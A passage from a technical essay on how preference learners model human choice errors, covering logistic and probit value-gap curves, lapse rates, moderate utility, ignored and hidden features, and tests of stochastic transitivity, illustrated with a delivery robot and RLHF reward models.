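| Logistic, $\beta = 5$ | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.01 |

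The cautious vector's probability falls almost to zero because it implies a large mistake on pair C, while the hurried vector stays plausible because it implies only small ones. The wrong answer to B favors the cautious vector over the true one by only 1.5 to 1, compared with 5.7 to 1 under fixed accuracy. The true vector ends with a lower probability than before, which seems right because a learner shouldn't be very sure after five questions that were mostly close calls.

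The remaining argument is about computation. Write $y = 1$ if the person picks the first option and $y = -1$ if they pick the second. The log-likelihood of all the answers is

$$-\sum_i \ln\left(1+e^{-y_i\,\beta\, w \cdot d_i}\right)$$

and each term is a concave function of $w$, meaning that it never curves upward. The sum is therefore concave too, so it has no false peaks. A program that keeps moving uphill will get to the top from any starting point. The probit curve has the same property.

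Under the fixed-accuracy model, the most probable weight vector is the one with the fewest disagreements. That count changes only when $w$ crosses a boundary, so its slope is zero almost everywhere and a program can't follow it to the minimum. With two features, a program can sweep through the angles instead. With many features the problem is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as the problem grows. Wilde and colleagues avoid this search by scoring a list of routes.

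A reward model loses concavity if it is a neural network, whose score is not a weighted sum of given features. Even with concavity, the likelihood has no maximum if some weight vector agrees with every answer, because making that vector longer always makes every answer more probable. The learner then needs a prior or a limit on the length of $w$.

### From simulated cars to chatbots

Sadigh and colleagues used a value-gap model for their simulated car. They kept the learner's probability distribution over weight vectors log-concave, meaning its logarithm has the single-peaked shape described above, and proved a bound on the number of rounds the method needs to converge.

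*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied the logistic curve to rewards predicted by a neural network. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and said which they preferred. The network predicted a reward for every moment, and the difference between the two clips' total rewards served as the value gap. An answer of "equally good" counted as half a vote for each clip, and pairs that the contractor could not compare were dropped. With about an hour of such feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip.

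Christiano and colleagues compare predicted reward to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings gives each player's chance of winning. In the common logistic version of Elo, a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. The number 400 is arbitrary, since another choice would rescale every rating without changing any prediction, and the scale of a learned reward is arbitrary in the same way.

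Language-model developers took over the method, and textbooks still present it as standard. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls Bradley–Terry the "canonical implementation" of a reward model, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as the basis of the most common training objective. For each pair of replies, training lowers the loss

$$-\ln \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected})\big)$$

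where $r$ is the score that the reward model gives a reply. This amounts to "logistic regression on reward differences", as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it. Researchers have also carried the formula over to newer designs. In *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* (2025), the judge is a language model that writes out its reasoning about a reply before giving a verdict, and training still maximizes a Bradley–Terry likelihood.

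Sun and colleagues accept that the model works but argue that developers don't need it, because a reward model only has to identify the best reply. Any score that ranks the replies correctly will do that, even if it gets the probabilities wrong. They propose training an ordinary classifier to predict, for each reply separately, whether it was the chosen one, and found this a workable alternative across more than 12,000 experimental runs. The argument is convincing when the score is used only to pick the best of several replies, but not when a robot has to decide how much to trust the twentieth answer it receives, because that decision depends on the probabilities.

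### The same beta in different units

The main criticism of value-gap models is that their predictions depend on the units of measurement. If an engineer halves both of the delivery robot's units while the learner keeps $\beta$ at 5 and the length of $w$ at 1, the predicted accuracy on pair B rises from 0.60 to 0.69, and the predicted error rate on pair A falls from one in 1,100 to one in 1.2 million.

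Wilde and colleagues say that the model uses an absolute error where it should use a relative one and has no mechanism to normalize it. That wording contains a second objection, which is about how people judge differences. Suppose one route takes eight seconds longer than another. If the utility of time is linear, a value-gap model predicts the same error rate whether the routes take about a minute or about an hour. People would surely notice the eight seconds more easily on the one-minute routes, and converting seconds to minutes cannot make the model reflect that.

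The simplest reply is to fix the length of $w$, which gives $\beta$ a definite value. Otherwise the learner could double $w$, halve $\beta$ and get identical predictions. But there are several ways to fix the length. Oh and colleagues require the weights to be non-negative and add up to 1. Under that rule the weights (0.6, 0.8), which have Euclidean length 1, become (0.43, 0.57), and $\beta$ has to rise from 5 to 7 to keep the error rates the same. For someone who cares only about time, the weights are (1, 0) under either rule and $\beta$ should stay at 5, so no single factor converts $\beta$ from one rule to the other.

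Fixing the length also makes the assumed reliability depend on what the person cares about. If the engineer halves the unit of time and leaves distance alone, every gap doubles for a person who cares only about time and stays the same for a person who cares only about distance. With $\beta = 5$, the assumed error rate on a gap of 1 is one in 150 for both people before the change. Afterwards, the first person's assumed error rate on the same choice is one in 22,000.

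Standardizing the features removes the effect of the engineer's choice of units. Sun and colleagues, for example, scale the features of each reply to lie between 0 and 1. But the scaled features depend on which options are in the collection. Suppose the time saved varies by 2 units across the robot's routes, and someone adds a very slow detour that stretches the range to 10. The scaled time differences between the original routes shrink to a fifth of their former size, so the learner predicts more mistakes on pair B, even from a person who has never seen the detour.

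Estimating $\beta$ works better, since logistic regression estimates the product $\beta w$ directly and so adjusts to the units. Training a reward model does this automatically, because the network can scale its scores to match the annotators' consistency. The objection about units is therefore a weak one against reward models. When a robot has only a few answers, however, they may all agree with some weight vector. The estimate must then rely on a prior, which again depends on someone's choice of units. Estimating one $\beta$ per task also does not solve the problem of the minute and the hour.

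Wilcox (2011), in *Stochastically More Risk Averse*, addresses this second problem for choices between lotteries, with a model called contextual utility. It divides the value gap by the range of values at stake:

$$P(\text{first}) = H\!\left(\beta\,\frac{V_1 - V_2}{V_{\text{best}} - V_{\text{worst}}}\right)$$

Here $V_1$ and $V_2$ are the values of the two lotteries, $V_{\text{best}}$ and $V_{\text{worst}}$ are the values of the best and worst prizes either could pay, and $H$ is the normal or logistic curve. A change of units multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction equally, so it cancels.

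Wilcox wanted to solve a problem with ordinary value-gap models, which can predict that a more cautious person takes the safe option less often. One of the paper's examples is a choice between £100 for certain and an even chance of £50 or £150. If a person's utility is the square root of the money, the certain £100 is better by 0.34. If it is the logarithm, which describes a more cautious person, the certain £100 is better by only 0.14. With the same $\beta$ for both people, the model therefore predicts that the more cautious person takes the £100 less often. Dividing each gap by that person's difference in utility between £50 and £150 changes the figures to 0.07 and 0.13, so the model now predicts that the more cautious person takes it more often.

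The idea of dividing by a range comes from hearing experiments in the 1950s, in which people confused the same tones more often when the full set covered a wider range. Wilcox found that contextual utility did at least as well as its rivals on one set of lottery choices.

When two robot routes have certain outcomes, the only values at stake are those of the two routes, so the range equals the size of the gap and the fraction is always 1 or −1. The error rate is then the same for every pair, as in the fixed-accuracy model. To differ from that model, the learner has to take the range from a wider context, such as the best and worst routes available for the trip. In the earlier example with the fast, middle and wide routes, that range is 0.5, and the gap between the middle and wide routes is a fifth of it. The hopeless detour would then be a problem again, although the hearing experiments suggest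 that a wider range may make people less precise, at least if they have seen the whole range. The range also depends on the unknown weights, so the log-likelihood is no longer concave. The learner could instead divide by the feature distance between the two routes, which would separate pair C from pair B.

A relative error can also come from Luce's rule. If an option's strength is a power of its utility, $v = u^\beta$, the odds depend on the ratio $u_1/u_2$ instead of the difference. Wilcox mentions that Holt and Laury's well-known study of lottery choices used this form. It handles the minute and the hour, but it needs every utility to be positive, and features that the options share no longer cancel out. Adding 10 to the utility of both routes would change the comparison from 1.7 and 1.2 to 11.7 and 11.2, and the model would predict a much less certain choice.

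### A slip on an easy question

The other serious criticism is that the logistic model makes too little allowance for lapses. With $\beta = 5$, it predicts a wrong answer to pair A only about once in 1,100 times, and people surely press the wrong button more often than that. The learner treats such a slip as overwhelming evidence. The mirror image of the true weight vector, (−0.6, −0.8), describes someone who wants the robot to be slow and to brush past people. One wrong answer to pair A multiplies the odds favoring the mirror image over the true vector by $e^7$, or about 1,100. Under fixed accuracy with $p = 0.85$, it multiplies them by only 5.7. Under the logistic model, a correct answer to the close pair B shifts the odds back by a factor of only 1.5, so it would take 18 such answers to outweigh the one slip.

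A wrong answer on pair A can still mislead a learner that rules out negative weights from the start. All the remaining weight vectors favor the first route, but some favor it by less than the true weights do. For a person who cares only about time, the gap is 1 and the probability of a wrong answer is one in 150. That is about 7 times the probability for the true person, and the same is true for a person who cares only about distance, so one misplaced click shifts the learner toward both extremes. The fixed-accuracy model gives all these candidates the same probability of a wrong answer, so the click doesn't change how likely the learner thinks each one is relative to the others.

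Reward models have the same weakness. Training weights each pair of replies by $1 - \sigma(\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the chosen reply's score minus the rejected one's. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes this as concentrating the training on pairs with similar scores. That is true when the model scores the chosen reply higher, but the weight is one half at a tie and approaches 1 when the model scores the rejected reply much higher. An obvious pair that the annotator mislabels by accident therefore gets about twice the weight of a toss-up.

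Estimating $\beta$ does not solve this. If a person slips on 2% of pairs as easy as A, a logistic curve needs a $\beta$ of about 2.8 to match that rate. A learner using that value would underrate the person's accuracy on close pairs, where slips are not the main source of error.

Researchers who study perception have long dealt with slips by adding a constant lapse rate to the curve. With probability $\ell$ the person answers at random, and otherwise they follow the logistic curve:

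$$P(\text{first}) = (1-\ell)\,\sigma(\beta g) + \frac{\ell}{2}$$

Christiano and colleagues did this with $\ell = 0.1$. They argued that human raters have a constant chance of error that does not shrink to zero however large the difference in reward becomes. Half of the random answers are right by luck, so accuracy levels off at 95%, and no single answer can shift the odds by more than a factor of 0.95/0.05, or 19. The wrong answer to pair A now favors the person who cares only about time by only 1.1 to 1. Accuracy on close pairs hardly changes, falling from 0.60 to 0.59 on pair B.

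The mixture also contains the other error models as special cases. With no lapses it is the logistic curve, with an infinite $\beta$ it is the fixed-accuracy model with $p = 1 - \ell/2$, and with both it is deterministic feedback. Oh and colleagues use the infinite-$\beta$ version in a program that learns what a chatbot user wants, even though they simulate the users with a logistic curve. They prove that a learner using a finite $\beta$ and no lapses is not guaranteed to find the true weights when it asks random questions.

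With a lapse rate, the log-likelihood levels off for very surprising answers instead of continuing to fall, so it is no longer concave and the program can get stuck at a local maximum. The learner also has to choose the lapse rate. Wilcox estimated a separate one for each of 53 people, but had 500 choices from each. And the lapse rate caps the effect of each answer separately, so two slips in the same direction can still shift the odds by 361 to 1.

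The lapse term was used in 2017 but did not become standard for language models. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) gives the standard loss as the plain logistic one. Omitting the lapse term seems a poor choice, since annotators who judge replies for hours will certainly misclick and the correction requires only one extra number.

A lapse rate only adds errors, so it can't help when the plain curve already predicts too many. Wilcox's data include pairs in which one lottery is at least as good as the other in every respect. People very rarely choose the worse lottery in such pairs, and value-gap models predict how rarely they do so poorly. Wilcox therefore drops the curve for these pairs and lets only lapses cause errors. For the robot, an equivalent pair would have one route that is slightly faster and also slightly farther from people, with a feature difference of (0.05,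 0.05). The value gap is 0.07, so the logistic curve with $\beta = 5$ predicts a correct answer only 59% of the time, about the same as for pair B, even though only pair B requires the person to trade time against distance.

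## Errors that depend on which features differ

The pair with feature difference (0.05, 0.05) suggests that the error rate depends on the value gap and on which features differ and by how much.

Researchers who accept this disagree about whether similarity makes a choice harder or easier. Some expect people to confuse similar options, which would make pair B harder than pair C. Others expect pair B to be easier because similar options are easier to compare.

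### Confusing options that look alike

Li and colleagues take the first view. Their simulated person starts from the answer that the true reward implies, and then gives the opposite answer with a flip probability $N$ that depends on the pair:

$$P(\text{first}) = T(\text{first})\,(1-N) + T(\text{second})\,N$$

Here $T$ is an ideal teacher's answer, which in the experiments is 1 for the better option and 0 for the worse one. If $N$ is constant, this is the fixed-accuracy model with $p = 1 - N$.

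In what they call trajectory similarity noise, $N$ falls as the distance between the two robot motions grows. They measure that distance either on the raw numbers that describe the motions or on a shorter summary from a neural network. The January 2026 version of their paper gives this example:

$$N = \min\left(1, \frac{1}{\lVert d \rVert^2}\right)$$

where $\lVert d \rVert$ is the feature distance.

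Someone who can't tell two options apart guesses, and so is right half the time. Under this formula, a person is wrong every time the options are less than one unit apart, so the formula doesn't describe confusion. The squared distance in pair B is 0.2, so the person always chooses the worse route, and a learner using the formula could reverse the answer. The flip probability is 50% for pairs A and D and 17% for pair C. The flip probability also depends on the units. If an engineer makes both units ten times smaller, it drops from 100% to 5% for pair B.

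In their experiments, Li and colleagues instead picked a threshold by hand to get the share of wrong answers they wanted. If the answer flips for every pair closer than the threshold, as in their other threshold rules, the person again always answers wrongly on the most similar pairs. Halving the example formula is a simple fix, because the error rate then never exceeds one half. The person then guesses on pair B and gets pair C right 92% of the time.

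Li and colleagues define several other kinds of noise:

- **Uncertainty-aware noise** flips the answers to the pairs whose predicted rewards are closest according to the learner's current reward model. This is closeness in value, but as the learner estimates it.
- **Feature magnitude noise** depends on the difference $\Delta$ in the average size of some chosen features, such as the torques on a robot's joints. The idea is that large torques make a motion look unstable and hard to judge.
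- **Adversarial noise** flips the answers that RIME, a program for filtering out wrong answers, is least likely to catch.
- **Hybrid noise** ranks pairs by a weighted average of two scores, one for the learner's uncertainty and one for similarity or magnitude.
- **Language model noise** comes from letting a language model that can read images give the answers.

The formula for magnitude noise has a problem of its own. Li and colleagues assume that $N$ is the same whichever motion comes first, but they set

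$$N = \sigma\big(\beta \ln(1+|\Delta|)\,\text{sign}(\Delta)\big)$$

With $\beta = 1$ and $\Delta = 1$, the flip probability is two thirds. Swapping the two motions changes the sign of $\Delta$ and makes the probability one third. The probabilities for the two orders add up to 1 whatever the torques are, so if the order is random, the formula flips half of all answers on average. Li and colleagues limit the number of flips in each batch, which reduces the total.

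Their evidence that errors follow similarity comes from the language models. In a task where a cart has to keep a pole upright, a small model got 46% of comparisons wrong, and a model ten times larger got 0.8% wrong. Most of the errors were on images that looked alike. But a value-gap model would predict the same errors, because when two images of the pole look alike, the angles are almost equal, and so are the values. Options that are close in features are always close in value too, so only pairs like B and C, with equal value gaps and unequal feature distances, can separate the two explanations.

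There is still a reasonable argument that B could be harder. If the person doesn't notice differences smaller than 0.5, they see no difference between the routes in pair B and have to guess, while in pair C they notice both differences. The argument only works if there is a threshold like this. If the person instead misjudged each feature by a random amount of fixed size, the errors in the perceived value gap would have the same spread in both pairs, and the result would be an ordinary value-gap curve. Even after noticing the differences in pair C, the person also has to decide whether a lot of time is worth a lot of distance from people, and similarity noise leaves out the difficulty of that decision.

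### Comparing options that share most of their features

The statistician L. J. Savage described a child who can't choose between a bicycle and a pony. A shopkeeper brings out a second bicycle, identical to the first except that it has a bell. The child immediately prefers it to the first bicycle, but still can't choose between it and the pony. The bell adds the same small value in both comparisons, but it settles only the choice between the bicycles because they have everything else in common.

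Henry Halff proposed a formula for this in a psychology journal in 1976. He and Natenzon (2023), in *Moderate Utility*, call it the moderate utility model:

$$P(\text{first}) = F\!\left(\frac{u_1 - u_2}{D_{12}}\right)$$

$F$ is an increasing curve such as the normal or logistic, and $D_{12}$ measures how different the two options are. $D$ has to behave like a distance, so going from one option to another through a third can't be shorter than going directly. If $D$ is the same for every pair, the formula becomes an ordinary value-gap model.

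The table uses the logistic curve with $\beta = 5$ and the feature distance as $D$. The last column uses the halved version of the similarity formula.

| Pair | Value gap only | Gap divided by distance | Similarity noise, halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.999 | 0.993 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| D | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.75 |

The similarity formula gives $\sigma(5 \times 0.08/0.45) = 0.71$ for pair B and $\sigma(5 \times 0.08/2.44) = 0.54$ for pair C, which reverses the order. It also makes pair A no easier than D, although one route in A is better on both features.

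Dividing the gap by the distance gives a much better prediction for the pair with difference (0.05, 0.05). The pair's gap is 0.07 and its distance is 0.071, so the predicted accuracy is 0.993, compared with 0.59 when the model uses only the gap.

He and Natenzon (2023), in *Random Choice and Differentiation*, split the feature difference into a pure quality part and a trade-off part that leaves the value unchanged. When $D$ is the ordinary feature distance, the quality part lies along the weight vector. It is (0.048, 0.064) in both B and C, which gives a value difference of 0.08. The trade-off part is (0.352, −0.264) in B, with length 0.44, and (1.952, −1.464) in C, with length 2.44. He and Natenzon propose the size of the trade-off as a measure of how complex a choice is, separate from the difference in value.

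With the length of $w$ fixed at 1, the ratio of gap to distance equals the distance from the true weight vector to the question's boundary. Pair C's boundary is less than 2 degrees from the true angle, and pair B's is about 10 degrees away. In this model, people make the most errors on the questions whose boundaries are closest to their true weights.

### Weights that change from moment to moment

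Dividing by distance can look like an arbitrary correction, but it follows from a simple assumption about how people choose. Suppose a person's weights shift slightly from one question to the next. They may have just been late for a meeting and care more about time, or have just had a robot brush past them and care more about distance. Write the weights at the moment of choice as $w + \eta$, where $\eta$ is normal with mean zero and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The person picks the first option when

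$$w \cdot d + \eta \cdot d > 0$$

The second term is a weighted sum of normal variables, so it is also normal, with variance $d^\top \Sigma\, d$. Therefore

$$P(\text{first}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{w \cdot d}{\sqrt{d^\top \Sigma\, d}}\right)$$

The denominator is a distance, and it equals $\tau$ times the feature distance if all the weights fluctuate independently with the same standard deviation $\tau$. Setting $\tau = 0.34$ gives accuracies of 0.70 for pair B and 0.54 for pair C, nearly the same as in the table. Pair C is harder because its large difference in time multiplies any small change in the relative importance of time.

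The same formula describes a crowd in which each person has fixed weights and never makes a mistake, but the weights vary between people. He and Natenzon show that the distribution of weights can be normal or any other elliptical distribution, meaning one whose contours are ellipses around the average weights.

The objection about units raised against the value-gap models does not apply to this model. Halving the unit of time doubles every time difference and halves both the weight on time and its fluctuations, so $w \cdot d$ and $d^\top \Sigma\, d$ stay the same, and so does the predicted accuracy. Multiplying the whole weight vector by a constant also leaves the predicted accuracy unchanged, as long as the fluctuations grow in proportion.

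The learner only gets this benefit if $\Sigma$ changes with the units. If it keeps using the plain feature distance after the engineer halves the unit of time, its predicted accuracy for pair B falls from 0.71 to 0.62. Estimating $\Sigma$ from the answers avoids this problem. He and Natenzon prove that choices between pairs determine both the weights and $\Sigma$ up to a few scale factors. But $\Sigma$ has 3 separate entries with two features and 55 with ten. A robot that asks 20 questions can't estimate 55 entries, so someone has to make assumptions about $\Sigma$ in advance, and those assumptions depend on the units.

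A more serious problem is that predicted accuracy depends only on the direction of $d$, not its size. A pair with difference (0.004, −0.002) has the same predicted accuracy as pair B, although its routes are a hundred times closer together and hardly anyone could tell them apart. If two routes differed only in time, the model would predict that people spot a saving of a millisecond as reliably as a saving of an hour. The researchers who expect people to confuse similar options are surely right about tiny differences.

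Adding a second source of error fixes this. If the person also misjudges the overall gap by a normal error with standard deviation $s$, the formula becomes

$$P(\text{first}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{w \cdot d}{\sqrt{s^2 + d^\top \Sigma\, d}}\right)$$

The formula acts like a value-gap model when the differences are small, because $s$ dominates, but the fluctuating weights dominate when the differences are large. With $s = 0.1$ and $\tau = 0.34$, accuracy is 0.54 on pair C and 0.67 on pair B, and accuracy on pair B falls to 0.53 if that pair shrinks to a tenth of its size. Economists who study consumer demand often add an error term like this one, partly because it makes estimation easier. Adding the term means having to choose a scale for $s$ again, but it seems worthwhile.

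### What three choices can reveal

It is possible to test these models without knowing anyone's weights, by looking at how choices among three options fit together. Suppose someone picks X over Y at least half the time and Y over Z at least half the time. There are three common rules for how often they should pick X over Z:

- **Weak stochastic transitivity:** at least half the time.
- **Moderate stochastic transitivity:** at least as often as in the less consistent of the first two choices.
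- **Strong stochastic transitivity:** at least as often as in the more consistent of them.

If X is chosen over Y 60% of the time and Y over Z 80% of the time, the weak rule requires that X be chosen over Z at least 50% of the time, the moderate rule at least 60% and the strong rule at least 80%. The moderate rule used by He and Natenzon is slightly stricter, because the rate for X over Z must exceed the lower of the other two rates unless all three are equal. No finite set of answers would be enough to distinguish the two versions.

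Every value-gap model satisfies the strong rule, because the gap between X and Z is the sum of the other two gaps and so is at least as large as either. The fixed-accuracy model satisfies it too, since all three rates are $p$.

The moderate utility model obeys only the moderate rule. Write the first two gaps as $g_1$ and $g_2$ and the corresponding distances as $D_1$ and $D_2$. The distance from X to Z is at most $D_1 + D_2$, so

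$$\frac{g_1+g_2}{D_{XZ}} \;\ge\; \frac{g_1+g_2}{D_1+D_2} \;\ge\; \min\!\left(\frac{g_1}{D_1}, \frac{g_2}{D_2}\right)$$

The last step holds because the middle fraction always lies between the other two. Halff proved this in 1976. Junnan He and Paulo Natenzon proved the converse: if choices among a finite set of options obey their moderate rule, they fit the formula for some utilities, some distance and some curve $F$. If $D$ doesn't have to be a distance, the formula fits any choices that obey the weak rule.

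We can recreate the bicycle example with the delivery robot. Let Y and Z be the first and second routes in pair C, and let X be a version of Y that is better by 0.05 on both features.

| Model | X over Y | Y over Z | X over Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value gap only | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Gap divided by distance | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Similarity noise, halved | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

In the second row, the person almost always picks X over Y but picks X over Z only 58% of the time. This breaks the strong rule, which requires at least 99%, but not the moderate one.

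Similarity noise fails differently when a third route is added to pair B. The third route's value lies halfway between the other two, but its features are far from both, with a difference of (2, −1.45) from the second route. The halved formula gives a probability of 0.88 for choosing the best route over the middle one and 0.92 for the middle one over the worst, but only 0.50 for the best over the worst, because those two look alike. This breaks the moderate rule. Dividing by distance gives the opposite pattern, with probabilities of 0.52, 0.52 and 0.71. The original similarity formula, without the halving, breaks even the weak rule, because the person would always pick the worst route over the best.

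The moderate rule is much more restrictive than the weak rule. Suppose all the pairs among five options are ranked by how consistently people choose in each. By He and Natenzon's calculation, the moderate rule allows fewer than one in 17 of the rankings that the weak rule allows. They also cite several experiments in which people broke the strong rule but kept the moderate one. For example, people compared the areas of similar rectangles more accurately than those of dissimilar ones.

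Pooling different people's answers complicates such tests. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) gives an example from a snack experiment in which participants chose KitKats over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time, and KitKats over fruit snacks only 61% of the time. These figures break the strong rule, but differences in taste could produce them even if nobody found chocolate hard to compare with fruit or ever made a mistake. The figures would be exactly the same if 58% of people ranked KitKats first and fruit last, 23% ranked fruit first and M&M's last, 16% ranked fruit first and KitKats last, and 3% ranked KitKats first and M&M's last.

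This is the crowd version of the fluctuating-weights model, which is why the two are hard to tell apart. The distinction matters a great deal for a robot with one owner, because differences between people can't explain why one person's answers vary. Si also shows that differences in taste can't explain everything. For example, mixing people who each obey the strong rule can't produce rates of 90%, 90% and 60%. Those rates also break the moderate rule, so they would be evidence against dividing by distance and for something like similarity noise.

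### Features the person ignores

Fluctuating weights average out over many questions, but repeating pair D doesn't help if the person never considers distance from people. That person gives the same answers as someone whose weights are (0.6, 0), so checking the answers for consistency won't reveal the problem.

Economists call this attribute non-attendance. They met it in surveys that ask people to choose between, say, train journeys that differ in price, travel time and number of changes. Respondents often simplify the task by leaving out one of these. If some of them ignore the price, a model that assumes everyone considered it will underestimate how much people care about money, and so overestimate what they would pay for a faster train. Researchers deal with this either by asking respondents which attributes they ignored or by inferring it from the choices. In the second approach, they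 assume that respondents fall into groups, each of which considers a different set of features $S$:

$$P(\text{first}) = \sum_S \pi_S\, \sigma\!\Big(\beta \sum_{k \in S} w_k d_k\Big)$$

where $\pi_S$ is the share of people, or of answers, in which only the features in $S$ count.

If the robot's owner overlooks distance from people in 30% of answers, with $\beta = 5$, accuracy on pair D is 0.53, compared with 0.73 under full attention. Making both differences in pair D ten times larger raises accuracy only to 0.70, because the owner still overlooks distance 30% of the time. Accuracy on pair A is 0.985, since time alone also favors the better route. A lapse rate would limit both pairs to the same maximum accuracy, but in this model the maximum depends on whether the ignored feature would have changed the answer.

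If there are many features and the person considers each one independently with probability $q$, these omissions start to look like the moderate utility model. The gap as the person sees it has mean $q\, w \cdot d$ and variance $q(1-q)\sum_k w_k^2 d_k^2$. When no single feature dominates, its distribution is close to normal, which gives

$$P(\text{first}) \approx \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{q}{1-q}}\;\frac{w \cdot d}{\sqrt{\sum_k w_k^2 d_k^2}}\right)$$

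The denominator measures how much the options differ in the features the person cares about. It doesn't depend on the features' units, because each weight multiplies its own feature difference. The formula applies only if the person overlooks different features in different questions, rather than always the same one. It is a poor approximation when there are only two features.

Merker and colleagues go further and let attention change with every question. For question $i$, feature $k$ has its own rationality parameter $\beta_{i,k}$:

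$$P(\text{first}) = \sigma\!\Big(\sum_k \beta_{i,k}\, w_k\, d_{i,k}\Big)$$

The robot cannot estimate these parameters from the person's answers, because each question adds one parameter per feature but only one answer. Instead, it sets the parameters to a positive value for the features it has told the person to focus on and to zero for the rest.

The robot uses demonstrations the person has already given to decide what to ask about. An earlier method from the same group sorts the features into those the person taught well, those the demonstrations left unclear, and those irrelevant to the task. The robot keeps what it learned about the first set, discards what it learned about the second, and assumes that the weights in the third are close to zero. Merker and colleagues call this starting point an informed prior.

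They tested it on a simulated robot arm that carried either a utensil past a stove or a cup of coffee past a laptop. They scored each learner by the true reward of the motions it rated highest. The learner with the informed prior scored 13.0% higher after five questions and 11.3% higher after ten than a standard learner that trusted all the demonstrations equally. The largest advantage was 30.8%, after four questions in one version of the stove task.

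Those gains came from the prior alone. In the same simulations, telling the person what to focus on added little. When the demonstrations had left only one feature unclear, this instruction helped at first but made the learner worse as the questions continued. Merker and colleagues explain that the answers didn't show how to balance the unclear feature against the others. In the route example, a person who looks only at distance prefers the route farther from people, whether distance matters a little or a lot. The only clue to the size of the weight is how often the person slips, and the learner can use that only if it already knows the right $\beta$.

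The explanations did better in a study with 12 people than in simulation. Each participant answered ten questions in each of two coffee-carrying tasks under four conditions, with and without the informed prior and with and without the explanation. The prior and the explanation each improved the learned weights significantly, and together they helped more than expected from their separate effects. Participants also found the questions easier with the explanation and reported less workload. The results probably differed because the simulated person attended to every feature unless told otherwise, so the explanation could only take information away, while real people probably weren't attending to every feature to begin with.

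The study was small, and the robot knew for certain which features the demonstrations had left unclear. Merker and colleagues also didn't measure whether participants ignored the features that weren't named, which is the assumption behind setting those features to zero. One participant was unsure how much to prioritize the named feature over the others, and another liked balancing them. If people keep weighing all the features, a learner that has set the others to zero will misinterpret their answers.

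### Features the learner lacks

A person can also seem to make mistakes because the learner is missing something. Suppose the person always chooses correctly given everything they care about. Let $h$ be the difference between the two options in a feature the learner doesn't have, and let $v$ be the person's weight on it. The person picks the first option when

$$w \cdot d + v h > 0$$

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls anything that affects the answers but that the learner doesn't see "hidden context", written here as $h$. Its examples include the day of the week and who is answering. The effects of $h$ look like errors to the learner, and the pattern of those errors depends on how $h$ varies from pair to pair.

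First suppose that $h$ is normal with mean zero and standard deviation $s_h$, and unrelated to the features the learner knows. The product $vh$ is then normal with standard deviation $|v|s_h$, so among all pairs with the same $d$,

$$P(\text{first}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{w \cdot d}{|v|\,s_h}\right)$$

This is Thurstone's value-gap curve, even though the person never makes a mistake. If $|v|s_h$ is 0.34, it is almost identical to the logistic curve with $\beta = 5$. The result supports the value-gap models in tasks where the feature list omits many small considerations, since their sum will often be roughly normal.

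However, the curve describes answers across different pairs, not repeated answers to one pair. A missing feature tends to reverse the same answer every time, so a learner that treats ten repeated answers as independent will be far too confident.

Routes that differ a lot in the known features may also differ more in the missing ones, because they pass through different parts of the building. If $s_h$ grows in proportion to the feature distance, the formula becomes the moderate utility model. Pair C is then harder than pair B even if the person's weights are stable.

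Now suppose instead that the missing feature is rare but decisive. In a fraction $r$ of pairs, one route crosses an area that the person absolutely wants the robot to avoid, and it is equally likely to be the better or the worse route. In all other pairs the feature makes no difference. The person then seems to make a mistake only when the better route is the one that crosses the area, so

$$P(\text{apparent error}) = \frac{r}{2}$$

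whatever the value gap. With $r = 0.3$, the accuracy is 85% on every pair, exactly as in the fixed-accuracy model. The warehouse operator that Wilde and colleagues describe is close to this case. The result only holds while the missing feature outweighs the gap. If avoiding the area were worth 0.5, it would still reverse B, C and D but never A.

A missing feature of each kind gives a normal curve with a constant lapse rate. The learner therefore can't tell from the curve's shape alone whether a person sometimes presses the wrong button or sometimes has a good reason the learner doesn't know about.

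These derivations assume that the missing feature favors each side equally often. Suppose a route across a yard is better than the indoor route by 0.1, except on one day in ten, when the yard is icy and the route is worse by 2. On average the yard route is worse by 0.11, yet the person picks it nine times out of ten. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a learner using the Bradley–Terry formula will rank options by how often, on average, each is chosen over the others, a voting rule called the Borda count. The proof assumes unlimited answers about randomly chosen pairs and a learner that can give each option any score. Such a learner ranks the yard route first because the answers don't show how much worse it is on icy days.

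The damage to the weights is clearest when the missing feature is correlated with the known ones. Write $h = c \cdot d + e$, where $c$ describes how the missing feature tends to move with each known feature and $e$ is an unrelated normal remainder. The person's rule becomes

$$(w + vc)\cdot d + v e > 0$$

The remainder $e$ acts as ordinary noise, but the learner estimates the direction of $w + vc$ instead of $w$, and additional answers only increase confidence in that wrong direction.

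For example, suppose the fast routes tend to run through corridors that the cleaners have just mopped. Each unit of time saved comes with half a unit of wet floor on average, and the person's weight on wet floor is −0.4. The learner recovers the direction of (0.4, 0.8), an angle of 63 degrees instead of 53. These weights predict the person's choices well while the cleaners keep to their routine, because the weight on time saved includes the effect of the wet floor. If the cleaners change their schedule and the corridors are dry, the robot will still choose the wide route from the earlier example, worth 1.6 to its owner, over the middle route, worth 1.7.

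## What choice experiments show about human error rates

These models predict different patterns of mistakes, so experimenters should be able to test which one fits best. But they can observe only people's choices, not their utilities, so they can't simply count the wrong answers.

An experimenter can count how often people contradict themselves. When people choose between the same two gambles a second time, they commonly change 15 to 30% of their answers, even if only minutes have passed. If someone errs on a pair with probability $e$, independently each time, they change their answer whenever exactly one of the two answers is wrong:

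$$P(\text{change}) = 2e(1-e)$$

Under the fixed-accuracy model, the error rate $e$ is the same for every pair, so if people change 15 to 30% of their answers when asked again, $e$ is between 8 and 18%. This estimate can be wrong if $e$ varies between pairs. Suppose half the pairs are toss-ups and the person never errs on the rest. On average, 25% of their answers are wrong and 25% change when the questions are repeated, but the fixed-accuracy model gives an error rate of only 15%.

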